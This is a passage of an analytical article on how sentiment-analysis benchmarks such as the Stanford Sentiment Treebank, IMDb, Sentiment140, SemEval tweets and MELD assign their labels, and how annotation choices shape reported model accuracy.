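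The instructions said that the phrases came from film reviews and that the study was about how speakers "convey emotional information". They gave "awesome movies and books" as an example of a very positive phrase and "the newspaper" as a neutral one. They did not define sentiment, and said that the task was highly subjective and generally had no right answer. A worker could have rated the writer's opinion of the film, the writer's feelings, or the worker's own reaction to the words. It would be hard to say which of these applied for many phrases, such as "50s", "investigate" and "No worse", which appear in a task reproduced in the supplement.

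The researchers numbered the slider positions from 1 to 25 and averaged the three ratings. The released scores run from 0 to 1, and the conversion is

score = (average position − 1) / 24.

If two workers choose "somewhat positive" (position 17) and the third chooses "neutral" (position 13), the average position is 15.67 and the score is 0.61.

A treebank score records how positive a piece of text seemed, on average, to three annotators who saw only that text. For a full sentence, the score is often close to the critic's verdict. Pang and Lee's labels were all either positive or negative, but when annotators rated the same material, 2,242 of the 11,855 sentences (19%) received a neutral score.

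In the sentence "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny", the annotations mark "dark" as neutral, "disturbing" as negative, "surprisingly funny" as positive and the whole sentence as positive. Training on this tree gives a model information about how the second half outweighs the first, which a single label for the sentence would not provide.

### Five labels, or two

The five-label version, SST-5, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bands. Scores up to 0.2 are labelled very negative, up to 0.4 negative, up to 0.6 neutral, up to 0.8 positive, and above 0.8 very positive. Socher and colleagues considered five labels enough because most workers used only five of the slider's positions and rarely chose the extremes. SST-5 has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for development (adjusting a model's settings before the final test) and 2,210 for testing.

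The two-label version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences and merges "very negative" with "negative" and "very positive" with "positive". This leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. In a Stanford course notebook, Potts (2022), one of the treebank's makers, describes a three-label version for teaching that merges the same labels but keeps the neutral class.

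The table shows how these steps apply to two full sentences and three fragments. The fragments begin with "'s" because the parser splits "it's" into two words.

| Text | Rotten Tomatoes label | Treebank score | With five labels | With two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." | positive | 0.93 | very positive | positive |
| "Light, cute and forgettable." | positive | 0.60 | neutral | left out |
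| "'s haunting" | none | 0.597 | neutral | left out |
| "'s not" | none | 0.403 | neutral | left out |
| "'s not very interesting" | none | 0.292 | negative | negative |

Moving the slider by one step can change a fragment's label. The fragment "'s not" has a score of 0.403, which means that the three workers' slider positions added up to 32. It is neutral in the five-label and three-label versions and is left out of the two-label version, SST-2. If one worker had moved the slider one step further to the left, the sum would have been 31 and the score 0.389, making the fragment negative in all three versions. Similarly, "'s haunting" is one step short of positive.

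Such near misses are probably common. Socher and colleagues report that the ratings had an average variance of 9.7 on the 25-step scale. If this is the variance among the three ratings of a phrase, their average has a standard error of about √(9.7/3) = 1.8 steps, or 0.075 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each of the five bands is only 0.2 wide, so many phrases would receive a different label from another three workers, even if everyone followed the instructions carefully.

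Averaging workers' ratings hides the difference between a text with no sentiment and a text that people disagree about. A text scores 0.5 if three workers all choose "neutral", or if one chooses "positive", one "neutral" and one "negative". SST-5 labels both texts neutral, and SST-2 excludes them.

The names of the five labels are misleading too. If all three workers choose "positive" on the slider (position 21), the score is 0.83 and the SST-5 label is "very positive". If all three choose "somewhat positive", the label is "positive". The negative side works the same way. SST-5's labels are therefore about one grade stronger than the words the workers chose. A model trained on SST-5 can learn this shift from the data, but a model given only the label names cannot, and it will get some items wrong if it reserves "very positive" for extreme praise. This may account for some of the fine-tuned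 T5's lead over ChatGPT on SST-5, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

### Fragments without context

Two training sets are called SST-2. Zhang and colleagues used the one with 6,920 full sentences. GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests from 2018, distributes the other, which has about 67,000 items, mostly fragments from the parse trees. The test set has 1,821 full sentences in both cases.

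One item in the larger training set consists only of the words "i will be" and is labelled positive. The phrase could begin either praise or a complaint, and the workers who rated it could not tell which because the researchers had deliberately removed the context. The label means only that three ratings of these words averaged above 0.6. It does not reflect the critic's verdict or the rest of the sentence. Two workers choosing "somewhat positive" because the phrase sounded confident would have been enough, even if the third rated it neutral.

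Other items have the same problem. "Excited about on this dvd" is labelled positive, although it could easily come from a sentence saying there is nothing to get excited about. "Funny yet" is also labelled positive, although "yet" suggests that a complaint or a contrasting compliment follows. Both labels are sensible answers to the question the workers faced, but they may be wrong for the full sentences.

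Removing neutral items makes this worse. By Potts's count, 81,658 of the 159,274 different phrases in the training data are neutral (51%), compared with 1,624 of the 8,544 full sentences (19%). Most short fragments express no sentiment, but among thousands of them, a few will get slightly high or low average ratings by chance. The cut at 0.4 and 0.6 keeps these few, which may include "I will be", and discards the ones rated neutral.

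Including fragments in the test can also inflate a reported score. Socher and colleagues' best model had an accuracy of 45.7% on full sentences with five labels, but 80.7% when they counted phrases of every length. Those phrases include many single words, such as "the" and "and", that are obviously neutral. With two labels, the same model scored 85.4% on full sentences and 87.6% on all phrases. To interpret an accuracy for the treebank, a reader therefore needs to know the number of labels and whether the test included fragments.

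The fragment labels do help with training. When Socher and colleagues added them to the full-sentence labels, the same model's two-label accuracy on sentences rose from 79.8% to 85.4%. Two other models gained 4.2 and 2.9 points from the added labels. Most fragment labels must carry useful information, even if some are arbitrary. These were small models from 2013 that learned about sentiment mainly from the treebank, so a current language model, trained on far more text, may gain less.

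The odd fragments hardly matter in zero-shot tests on SST-2, because the test items are sentences. They matter more in few-shot tests, where a researcher who picks labelled examples at random from the larger training set could show the model "i will be" as a typical positive text.

### Leaving out the middle

IMDb and SST-2 both leave out texts in the middle of the scale, but they define the middle differently. IMDb leaves out reviews whose writers gave 5 or 6 stars, while SST-2 leaves out sentences that annotators, on average, rated neither positive nor negative. SST-2 can therefore exclude a neutral sentence from a glowing review, but it would keep a furious sentence from a 6-star review.

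In both cases the remaining texts are easier to classify. A model might estimate how many stars the writer gave and answer "positive" whenever its estimate is above 5.5. It would get a 5-star review wrong if it overestimated the rating by more than half a star, but a 4-star review only if it overestimated by more than one and a half. Without the 5-star and 6-star reviews, the model can misjudge every text by one star and still get a perfect score.

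Pang and Lee tested how well people can tell ratings apart. The two researchers read pairs of reviews by the same critic, with the ratings removed, and judged whether the first was more positive than the second, less positive or equally positive. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. They measured the true difference between ratings in "notches" of half a star, on a scale of four or five stars.

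| Difference in rating | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 notches or more | 50 | 100% |
| 2 notches | 41 | 83% |
| 1 notch | 67 | 69% |
| none | 20 | 55% |

The closest ratings on opposite sides of IMDb's gap are 4 and 7 stars. That difference of three stars out of ten equals three notches on a five-star scale, and neither reader made a mistake at that distance. This fits the idea that the gap removes the hard cases, but the test was small and in one respect easier than IMDb. The readers compared two texts by the same critic, while an IMDb classifier judges single reviews by thousands of people, who may use stars differently.

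Even a simple classifier does well on the remaining examples. In 2011, Maas and colleagues tested one that used only the words in a review, not their order, and it reached 87.8% accuracy on IMDb. Similar classifiers scored between 79% and 83% on the two-label treebank sentences. Length probably explains much of that difference. Socher and colleagues note that such classifiers can succeed on long texts by picking up a few strong words such as "awesome", and a single sentence contains fewer of them.

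Excluding middling reviews raises a modern model's score more when such reviews are common and the model handles them badly. Suppose 15% of all reviews are middling, and a model is right on 65% of those and 95% of clear ones. Its accuracy on the full range would be 0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 65 = 90.5%, which is 4.5 points below its score on clear reviews. These numbers are invented, and the IMDb data can't supply real ones. The release includes another 50,000 reviews from across the rating range, intended for training without labels, but it omits their ratings, according to *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*.

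There is a good argument for leaving out middling reviews, because a benchmark is only useful if its gold labels are right, and a two-way label on a middling review is close to arbitrary. The Communion wafer sentence shows what can happen when a 3-star review has to be labelled positive or negative. If IMDb had included 5-star and 6-star reviews, models would lose points for answers a sensible reader could defend, and small differences between good models would be hard to interpret. Maas and colleagues followed earlier researchers in using only strongly positive and strongly negative reviews. These clear cases were enough for their purpose, which was to compare ways of representing word meanings.

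Some later research depends on such labels being reliable. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how to train models on mislabelled data. They changed 20% or 40% of the training labels in IMDb, SST-2 and other datasets, and compared the results with training on the original labels, listed as "0% noise". That comparison makes sense only if nearly all the original labels are correct, which is more plausible for clear reviews than for mixed ones.

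The argument justifies how the benchmark was built, but not reading the score as accuracy on reviews in general. A company that sorts customer feedback can't remove messages with mixed sentiment beforehand, because that would require knowing the rating the model is supposed to predict. IMDb accuracy therefore probably overstates how well a model would do on that feedback.

The name of each labelled file in the IMDb release contains the review's star rating, so researchers can calculate accuracy separately for each rating from 1 to 4 and from 7 to 10. If a model does much worse at 4 and 7 than at 1 and 10, it would probably do worse still at 5 and 6.

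Another option is to keep the middling texts and give them their own label. This avoids calling them positive or negative, but Pang and Lee noted in 2005 that researchers used "neutral" inconsistently. Some meant only texts that express no opinion, and others also included texts that express a mediocre one. A benchmark with a single neutral class gives the same label to a 5-star review that praises the cast but complains about the script and to "the newspaper", which expresses no opinion.

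## How tweets are labelled

Tweets come without star ratings, so researchers need another source of labels. Distant supervision infers the label from something the writer put in the tweet, usually an emoticon. Sentiment140, a widely used dataset, takes its training labels from emoticons. The alternative is to pay annotators to read the tweets. The SemEval competitions, the source of the tweets on which ChatGPT scored 69.4%, used this method.

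### Sentiment140

Alec Go, Richa Bhayani and Lei Huang built Sentiment140 in 2009 as a student project at Stanford. Their report, *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, describes the following steps:

1. Every two minutes, a program asked Twitter for 100 tweets that contained ":)" or ":(", or a variant of either.
2. The students removed retweets, duplicates and any tweet with both kinds of emoticon.
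3. They labelled tweets with a happy emoticon positive and tweets with a sad one negative.
4. They deleted the emoticons from the text.
5. They replaced usernames and links with placeholders, and cut long runs of a repeated letter to two.

They stopped when they had 800,000 tweets of each kind. Without step 4, a program could get every training tweet right by looking for the emoticon, and would learn nothing about the words. The step also changes the task, which a University of Toronto course page that uses the dataset describes as working out which type of emoticon the tweet contained.

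Unlike the training tweets, the test tweets have labels that the students assigned by hand. The students found these tweets by searching for topics, and included tweets with and without emoticons. TensorFlow's description of the data gives the example "Lyx is cool", which came from a search for "lyx", a document editor. Accuracy on the test tweets measures how often a model agrees with human readers, while accuracy on held-out training tweets measures how well it guesses emoticons. Papers may report either figure as accuracy on Sentiment140.

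Later papers disagree about whether the dataset has a neutral class, probably because the report and the released files differ. Go, Bhayani and Huang left neutral tweets out of both training and testing, and tested on 182 positive and 177 negative tweets. The released training file has no neutral tweets either, because its 1.6 million tweets are split evenly between positive and negative. But the released test file has 498 tweets, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "sentiment140"*, and the other 139 are neutral. A model trained only on the emoticon labels would get all 139 wrong, so a reader needs to know whether a score covers 359 tweets or 498. Both test sets are also small, and an accuracy of 80% on 359 tweets has a margin of error of about 4 points.

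### What is lost with the emoticon

Three invented tweets show how deleting the emoticon can separate the label from the text.

| Tweet as posted | Label | Likely reading without the emoticon |
|---|---|---|
| "Last day at the bakery :(" | negative | neutral or unclear |
| "Two hours on hold with the bank. Living the dream :)" | positive | negative |
| "Hi, my parcel still hasn't come, could you check please? :)" | positive | negative or neutral |

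The baker's tweet expresses regret only through its emoticon. The label is right about the writer, but the remaining words don't support it, and someone glad to leave could post the same words with a happy face. In the tweet about the bank, the smile is part of the joke, so the label is wrong even for the complete tweet. The customer with the missing parcel added a smile to be polite, so the label reflects the politeness instead of the complaint.

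*A :) Is Worth a Thousand Words*, by Boia, Faltings and colleagues, measured how often a tweet's emoticon and words express different sentiments. Ten people were each given 120 tweets, a third with a happy emoticon, a third with a sad one and a third with none. They labelled each tweet's words with the emoticon hidden, then saw the emoticon and labelled the whole tweet. The table gives their answers as percentages.

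| Emoticon | Visible | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | no | 56.3 | 12.7 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| Happy | yes | 71.4 | 5.7 | 15.1 | 7.8 |
| Sad | no | 19.3 | 58.6 | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| Sad | yes | 7.6 | 77.3 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

Boia and colleagues conclude that a tweet's emoticon agrees with its words "only slightly better than random". That seems too harsh, because participants had four answers to choose from. When participants judged the words positive or negative, their answer matched a happy emoticon 82% of the time and a sad one 75% of the time. They found no clear sentiment in the words more often than they found one that contradicted the emoticon.

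If the same rates held for Sentiment140's training tweets, the words would match the label in about 57% of them, contradict it in 16% and express no clear sentiment in 27%. A person who read the words correctly and guessed at random on the unclear tweets would get the emoticon right about 71% of the time. A model could score higher without understanding sentiment any better, for example by learning that tweets about exams tend to end in a sad face even when the words express no feeling. The study was small, though, and its tweets date from 2011.

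Agreement is higher when the people labelling tweets can see the symbols. *The emojification of sentiment on social media* (Yin, Alkhalifa and Zubiaga, 2021) compared SemEval's human labels with a list of positive and negative emoticons and emojis. Of the 731 tweets that contained a listed symbol, annotators had given 79% the matching label, 17% a neutral label and 4% the opposite label. These figures somewhat overstate how well symbols match human labels, because Yin and colleagues had removed ambiguous emoticons from the list after checking it against SemEval labels.

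They also found a positive symbol in 19 of the 90 tweets that annotators labelled negative (21%), but a negative symbol in only 9 of the 519 positive tweets (2%). Distant supervision would therefore label about a fifth of these negative tweets as positive, including ironic ones and probably polite complaints.

Hashtags can be worse labels than emoticons. *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events* (2017) reports that only 43% of tweets with #Imwithher, a slogan of Hillary Clinton's supporters in the 2016 election, were positive about her, and that 27% used it sarcastically. Adding such hashtags to a classifier's input lowered its accuracy.

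Distant supervision has no natural way to produce a neutral class. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) treats tweets without a happy or sad emoticon as neutral, but many people express strong feelings without one. The same work describes early classifiers trained on automatic labels that predicted other automatic labels with up to 70% accuracy, but hardly beat chance on film reviews and news.

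Labelling tweets by their emoticons still has advantages. Like IMDb's stars, an emoticon comes from the writer, so no annotator has to guess what the writer felt. The method also costs almost nothing, which matters most for languages with few labelled texts. *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) applies it to English and to Sepedi and Setswana, two southern African languages. It labels tweets by their emojis, collects the words that occur in those tweets, and uses the words to label tweets without emojis. As with the Rotten Tomatoes extracts, wrong labels do less harm in training than in a test set.

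### How SemEval chose its tweets

SemEval ran a Twitter sentiment task every year from 2013 to 2017. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers selected tweets that year. To find popular topics, they used a program to search millions of tweets for names of people, products, places and events. Most of the tweets it found were neutral, so they kept only those containing a word with a positive or negative score above 0.3, in at least one of its senses, in SentiWordNet, a dictionary of sentiment scores. They then chose 200 topics with at least 100 tweets each. They rejected ambiguous topics such as "Barcelona", which is both a city and a football club, and removed tweets that mentioned a topic without being about it. According to *SemEval-2014 Task 9*, the organisers also combined popular topics with a SentiWordNet filter in 2013 and 2014.

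Nakov and colleagues acknowledge that the filter biases the data to some degree. It removes many tweets with no sentiment, but also those that express a feeling in words the dictionary doesn't rate. The neutral tweets that pass the filter are harder to classify because each contains a word that could mislead a simple program. The focus on popular topics also excludes much of what people post. *On Assessing the Sentiment of General Tweets* describes a random sample in which most tweets, such as "Good thing i have no work today", concerned no popular topic.

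For *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, the organisers started from topics trending on Twitter, including Donald Trump, Aleppo, gun control and vegetarianism (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017). The new test set was much more negative than earlier ones, perhaps because of these topics.

| Test set | Tweets | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,813 | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| 2014 | 1,853 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
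| 2015 | 2,392 | 43% | 41% | 15% |
| 2016 | 20,632 | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| 2017 | 12,284 | 19% | 48% | 32% |

A model that labels too many tweets negative would lose more accuracy on the 2014 set than on the 2017 set, because fewer of its negative labels would be correct. Accuracy on SemEval tweets is therefore hard to interpret without the year of the test set.

### The question and the examples

In 2013, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the overall sentiment of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral and marked the words that expressed it, according to *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015). From 2016, workers labelled each tweet as highly positive, positive, neutral, negative or highly negative, once overall and once towards a given topic. The 2016 form also had a checkbox for sarcasm.

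Like the instructions for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the question doesn't say what makes a text positive, but the organisers' examples give some guidance.

| Example shown to workers | Overall | Towards the topic |
|---|---|---|
| "Saturday without Leeds United is like Sunday dinner it doesn't feel normal at all" | weakly negative | Leeds United: highly positive |
| "Apple releases a new update of its OS" | neutral | Apple: neutral |
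| "Refugees are facing difficulties" (translated from Arabic) | weakly negative | refugees: neutral |

The football fan misses the team, so the overall label reflects the unpleasant feeling, while the topic label reflects affection for the club. The sentence about refugees expresses no feeling or opinion, so its overall label can only come from the event. Rosenthal and colleagues told workers to ignore good or bad events when judging sentiment towards the topic, but this example shows that events could count towards the overall label. By the same reasoning, the invented tweet about landing late in Leeds before a rail strike would be weakly negative overall and neutral towards Leeds.

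Most model comparisons use the overall label. It fits Burnham's reading of the SemEval labels as valence fairly well, except that it can also reflect the character of an event. A company that wants to know what people think of its product needs the topic label. The two labels can conflict, so a model that correctly detects the fan's affection for Leeds United is marked wrong if the benchmark scores the overall label.

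The 2014 sarcasm test set has only 86 tweets. The organisers collected tweets with the hashtag #sarcasm and removed the hashtag before showing the tweets to workers. The tweet "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday" has a negative label, although "Thanks" on its own counts as positive. Unlike in Sentiment140, people judged the text without the telltale marker, so the label depends on what a reader can find in the words.

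### From five votes to one label

Five workers usually labelled each tweet. Until 2015, the organisers accepted a label if a majority chose it and discarded the tweet otherwise. Nakov and colleagues report that this removed about half of the tweets.

That is a surprisingly large share. With five votes and three possible labels, there is no majority only when the votes split two, two and one, which would happen 37% of the time if everyone answered at random. Something else must have contributed, such as rejected answers or a finer set of labels at the voting stage. Whatever the cause, the remaining tweets were probably easier to label than the ones the organisers threw away.

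The organisers originally asked workers to separate "objective" tweets, which state facts, from "neutral" ones, which are subjective but neither positive nor negative. Agreement was consistently very low, so they merged the two under "neutral". This made the labels more consistent, but it gave "neutral" the same two meanings that Pang and Lee had noticed in research on reviews.

In 2016 and 2017, the organisers kept tweets without a majority. If at least three workers agreed on one of the five grades, that grade became the label. Otherwise, the organisers converted the grades to numbers from −2 (highly negative) to 2 (highly positive), averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They rounded at 0.4 and 1.4 instead of 0.5 and 1.5 to offset the tendency of averages to fall near zero. For the three-class task, they then merged the two positive grades into one class and the two negative grades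 into another.

The order of these steps can change the label. Suppose five workers vote −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2. No grade has three votes, and the average is −0.2, so the tweet is labelled neutral, although three workers considered it negative and none considered it neutral. If the organisers had merged the grades before counting votes, the label would have been negative.

Averaging decided the labels of 7,928 (38%) of the 20,632 tweets in the 2016 test set. All five workers agreed on 2,760 (13%), and a majority agreed on 9,944 (48%). For some of the averaged tweets, the workers disagreed only about strength, such as positive versus highly positive, and merging the grades removes that disagreement. For others, a neutral label hides disagreement over whether the tweet is positive or negative, as averaging also does in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

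The 2017 SemEval test set includes and labels tweets whose sentiment is disputed, whereas IMDb and SST-2 leave out examples from the middle of the scale. This difference is one reason to expect lower accuracy on tweets, even from a model that is equally good at interpreting tweets and movie reviews.

### Scoring and TweetEval

SemEval's main score until 2016 was the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative. Neutral tweets still affected it, as *SemEval-2013 Task 2* points out, because labelling a neutral tweet positive lowers a model's precision for the positive class. In 2017 the organisers switched to average recall, which is the share of tweets in each class that the model labels correctly, averaged over positive, neutral and negative. A program that labels every tweet neutral scores 48.3% accuracy on the 2017 test set but only 33.3% average recall.

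Many recent papers use these tweets through TweetEval, a collection of seven tweet-classification tasks that Barbieri and colleagues released in 2020. Its sentiment task reuses the overall labels from SemEval-2017, with three classes and the same 12,284 test tweets. It has 45,615 training tweets, the number Zhang and colleagues used to fine-tune T5. TweetEval reports average recall for sentiment, so its scores are not directly comparable with accuracy on the same tweets. Much of the training data comes from years when the organisers discarded tweets without a majority label, while the test tweets come from 2017, when the organisers kept them.

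### Keeping the disputed tweets

Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sentiment Analysis: It's Complicated!* that benchmarks should keep tweets whose sentiment people disagree about and put them in a separate class, "complicated", because a model in use can't skip them.

The dataset contains 7,026 English tweets from North America in five groups: sports, food, media, commercial technology and general. Tweets in the first four groups were chosen by keyword. Five annotators decided whether each tweet expressed sentiment and, if so, whether it was positive, negative or complicated. The instructions recommended "complicated" for mixed or ambiguous sentiment. The tweets were not filtered for sentiment words, and 60% were objective by majority vote.

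| Agreement among the five annotators | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2,415 | 34.4% |
| Four | 2,090 | 29.7% |
| Three | 1,968 | 28.0% |
| Two at most (disputed) | 553 | 7.9% |

One disputed tweet reads "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" ("rn" means "right now"). Two annotators labelled it positive, two negative and one objective. Each label is reasonable, since the writer loves the food, is unhappy to be without it and is reporting a fact.

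Only 62 tweets had a majority of votes for "complicated", and the vote was unanimous for only one, a complaint that an iPhone was "so big and hard to use but I still like it". Kenyon-Dean and colleagues added the 553 disputed tweets to the class, bringing it to 615 tweets, or 8.75% of the total. Requiring four matching votes would remove about 36% of the tweets. STS-Gold, another Twitter dataset, had three annotators per tweet and dropped the 26.5% on which they disagreed.

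The researchers then trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model, with and without the 615 tweets. Its macro F1 was 0.669 without them, using three classes, and 0.512 with them, using "complicated" as a fourth class. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second average includes the new class, which had an F1 of only 0.163. That accounts for most of the drop, since the average F1 for the three original classes fell by only about 0.04, to 0.629.

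Agreement among annotators made a larger difference. The classifier trained on all the three-class data had a macro F1 of 0.803 on unanimous tweets, 0.680 on tweets with four matching votes and 0.533 on tweets with three. A researcher could therefore raise the score by 0.13 over the full three-class set, without improving the classifier, by testing only on unanimous tweets.

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues take these results as evidence that annotators disagree because the tweets are difficult, not because the annotators are careless. The scores alone can't establish this, because wrong gold labels would also lower them, and a label with three votes out of five is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one. Better evidence is that every annotator had passed a test, and that when the researchers tried including complicated tweets among the test questions, good annotators protested at the supposedly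 correct answers.

The fourth class combines tweets that clearly express mixed feelings with tweets that divided the five people who labelled them, and another five might agree on some of those. The classifier found only 14% of the tweets in this class, and four out of five tweets it put there had a different label. A larger language model might do better, but it would still have to predict how a small group of people voted.

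The researchers' other proposal, which avoids this problem, is to release every annotator's vote, as they did with their own data. Anyone can then calculate a model's accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed tweets, or replace the rule that turned the votes into labels.

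## How television dialogue is labelled

EmotionLines, MELD and EmoryNLP all take lines from the sitcom *Friends*. They are mainly emotion benchmarks, for which annotators chose an emotion such as anger or joy for each line. MELD and EmoryNLP then group these emotions into positive, negative and neutral, so their sentiment labels depend on both the annotators' choices and how the researchers grouped the emotions.

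### EmotionLines: reading the script

For *EmotionLines*, Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2018) downloaded scripts for the first nine seasons and treated each scene as a dialogue. They drew 250 dialogues from each of four length bands, the shortest with 5 to 9 lines and the longest with 20 to 24. The resulting 1,000 dialogues have 14,503 lines. The other half of the collection, which MELD does not use, consists of private Facebook messages.

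Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each dialogue and labelled every line as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. They earned 10 to 25 cents per dialogue, depending on its length, and had to think for at least three seconds before choosing an answer. They were told to consider the whole dialogue, because the same words can express different emotions. In one scene Monica says "Okay!" with joy, while in another Ross says it in anger and Rachel says it neutrally.

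Chen, Hsu and colleagues showed the workers only text because they worried that annotators who watched videos might judge the face and voice without taking in the words. Annotators had watched videos for IEMOCAP, an older collection of acted conversations. Labels based on the script also suit tests of text-only models, because the model and the annotators have the same information.

The researchers used the emotion with the most votes as the gold label. If a line drew more than two different emotions, they labelled it "non-neutral" instead, as they did for 19.1% of the *Friends* lines. This label can't be converted into sentiment because it doesn't indicate whether the emotion is pleasant.

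Agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34 (a version of kappa for more than two annotators, with the same scale). *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) reports that the five workers disagreed on 72.6% of the lines in EmotionLines and that 14.3% had no majority. The second figure equals the share of "non-neutral" lines in the *Friends* dialogues and Facebook messages together, so both percentages probably cover the whole collection.

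### MELD: watching the scene

*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) adds sound and pictures to EmotionLines. The researchers used subtitles to find when each line is spoken, and required the lines of a dialogue to be in order and from a single scene. This exposed errors in EmotionLines. One dialogue has four lines from season 6 followed by three from season 5, so the workers who labelled it had relied on a false context. After the researchers corrected such cases, MELD had 1,433 dialogues and 13,708 lines.

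Three graduate students with strong English then labelled every line again, this time with the video clip. The majority label became the gold label. When all three chose different emotions for a line, the researchers removed the entire dialogue, for a total of 89 lines in 11 dialogues.

| Emotion | Lines in EmotionLines | Lines in MELD |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6,530 | 6,436 |
| Joy | 1,710 | 2,308 |
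| Surprise | 1,658 | 1,636 |
| Anger | 772 | 1,607 |
| Sadness | 498 | 1,002 |
| Disgust | 338 | 361 |
| Fear | 255 | 358 |
| Non-neutral | 2,772 | – |

When MELD's annotators relabelled the dialogue in EmotionLines using the video clips, the numbers of angry and sad lines roughly doubled, while the numbers of neutral and surprised lines hardly changed. One of the new angry lines is Chandler's "This guy fell asleep!" From the script alone, he could be amused, surprised or annoyed, and EmotionLines labels the line "non-neutral". In the clip he looks angry and frustrated and his voice is high, so the MELD annotators labelled it anger. A sentiment benchmark can count the line as negative with the new label, but couldn't use the old one because "non-neutral" doesn't distinguish positive from negative.

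Kappa rose from 0.34 in EmotionLines to 0.43 in MELD, which Poria and colleagues attribute to the video. That is plausible, but they also replaced crowd workers with graduate students, briefed them with examples and dropped the "non-neutral" label. An experiment in which the same people labelled some lines with video and others without would separate the effect of the video from that of the other changes. They also point out that only 89 lines lacked a consensus in MELD, compared with 2,772 in EmotionLines. This comparison is biased in MELD's favour because each line had three labellers instead of five, and three people are less likely than five to give three different answers.

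The 89 lines also make MELD's labels look more reliable than they are. Two annotators who labelled at random, choosing each emotion as often as it occurs, would agree on about 28% of the lines. A kappa of 0.43 implies that pairs of MELD's annotators agreed on about 59%. Since the three annotators hardly ever chose three different emotions, roughly four in ten gold labels must be unanimous, and the rest were decided by two votes to one.

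### From emotion to sentiment

MELD derives its sentiment labels from its emotion labels by a simple rule. The table shows the rule applied to the 2,610 lines of the test set.

| Emotion | Lines in the test set | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,256 | neutral |
| Joy | 402 | positive |
| Anger | 345 | negative |
| Surprise | 281 | positive or negative, judged line by line |
| Sadness | 208 | negative |
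| Disgust | 68 | negative |
| Fear | 50 | negative |

The result is 1,256 neutral lines (48.1%), 833 negative (31.9%) and 521 positive (20.0%). Subtraction shows that the annotators judged 162 of the surprised lines negative and 119 positive.

Surprise needs separate treatment because it can be pleasant or unpleasant. When Joey tells his agent Estelle that he never left her, her "Really?!" is a positive surprise. Chandler's "Tonight? You-you didn't say it was going to be at nighttime" is a negative one. The annotators could not label a surprise neutral. MELD labels Chandler's "Look!", just before "This guy fell asleep!", as surprise, so they had to call it positive or negative even if he was only pointing something out.

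The neutral class is also unusual in that it contains lines in which the annotators saw none of the six emotions. If a character calmly reports that the landlord is selling the building, the label should be neutral, although the news is bad. Under SemEval's instructions, annotators could label the same sentence "weakly negative".

The rule also removes some disagreements between annotators. For example, the three annotators labelled the line "You know? Forget it!" as sadness, disgust and anger. All three emotions are negative, so the annotators agreed on sentiment. Similarly, a model that mistakes disgust for anger is marked wrong on emotion but not on sentiment.

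### A kappa of 0.91

Poria and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for "the entire sentiment annotation task", compared with 0.43 for emotions. This suggests that the annotators often disagreed about which emotion a character felt but almost never about whether it was pleasant.

However, the annotators only had to choose a sentiment for the 1,636 surprised lines, which make up 12% of MELD. The other 88% of the sentiment labels follow from emotions that the majority vote had already settled. If the researchers counted those lines as agreement, even random answers on the rest would produce a high kappa. Suppose each annotator had tossed a coin for every surprised line. Two annotators would then agree on

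0.88 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.94

of all lines. Over the whole of MELD, 30.5% of the lines are negative, 47.0% neutral and 22.5% positive, so chance agreement is 0.305² + 0.470² + 0.225² = 0.36, and

kappa = (0.94 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.91.

This exactly matches the reported value. On this reading, 0.91 is close to the lowest kappa the method could give and is not evidence that the annotators agreed about surprise.

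The kappa of 0.91 would mean much more if it covered only the surprised lines. With two classes of similar size, it would correspond to agreement on about 95% of those lines. Poria and colleagues do not explain which lines they counted, but the word "entire" suggests that the figure covers all the lines.

A third possibility is that they converted each annotator's emotion labels into sentiment before comparing them. In that case two annotators would have agreed on the sentiment of 94% of the lines but on the emotion of only 59%, so nearly all their disagreements would have been between emotions of the same polarity. This is unlikely given the published examples, such as "Or, call an ambulance", which annotators labelled as anger, surprise and neutral.

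The 0.91 therefore doesn't show that three people independently judged the sentiment of every line and nearly always agreed. Nobody appears to have measured that kind of agreement on MELD. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, four new annotators relabelled 200 MELD lines, but they also chose emotions rather than sentiment, and their kappa was again 0.43.

### What the label describes

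A sentiment label in MELD records the valence of the emotion a fictional character seems to feel, rather than an opinion about something. For example, Chandler's "I'm so sorry!" is labelled sadness and therefore negative, though he isn't judging anything to be bad.

Nobody can check a label for television dialogue with the person who had the feeling, whereas Li and colleagues asked social media users about their own posts. Scriptwriters wrote the words, an actor decided how to say them, and the annotators judged the performance. The audience's reaction can differ from the character's emotion, and viewers may well laugh at "This guy fell asleep!" because Chandler is angry.

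The performance can also contradict the words. MELD labels the line "Great, now he is waving back" as disgust, and so as negative. Poria and colleagues use it to show why an annotator needs more than the script. The words alone suggest joy, but the speaker is frowning and their tone is flat. "Positive" is a reasonable prediction from the transcript alone, but it is scored as wrong. Sarcastic tweets cause similar problems, but the SemEval workers who labelled them had only the text, as a model does.

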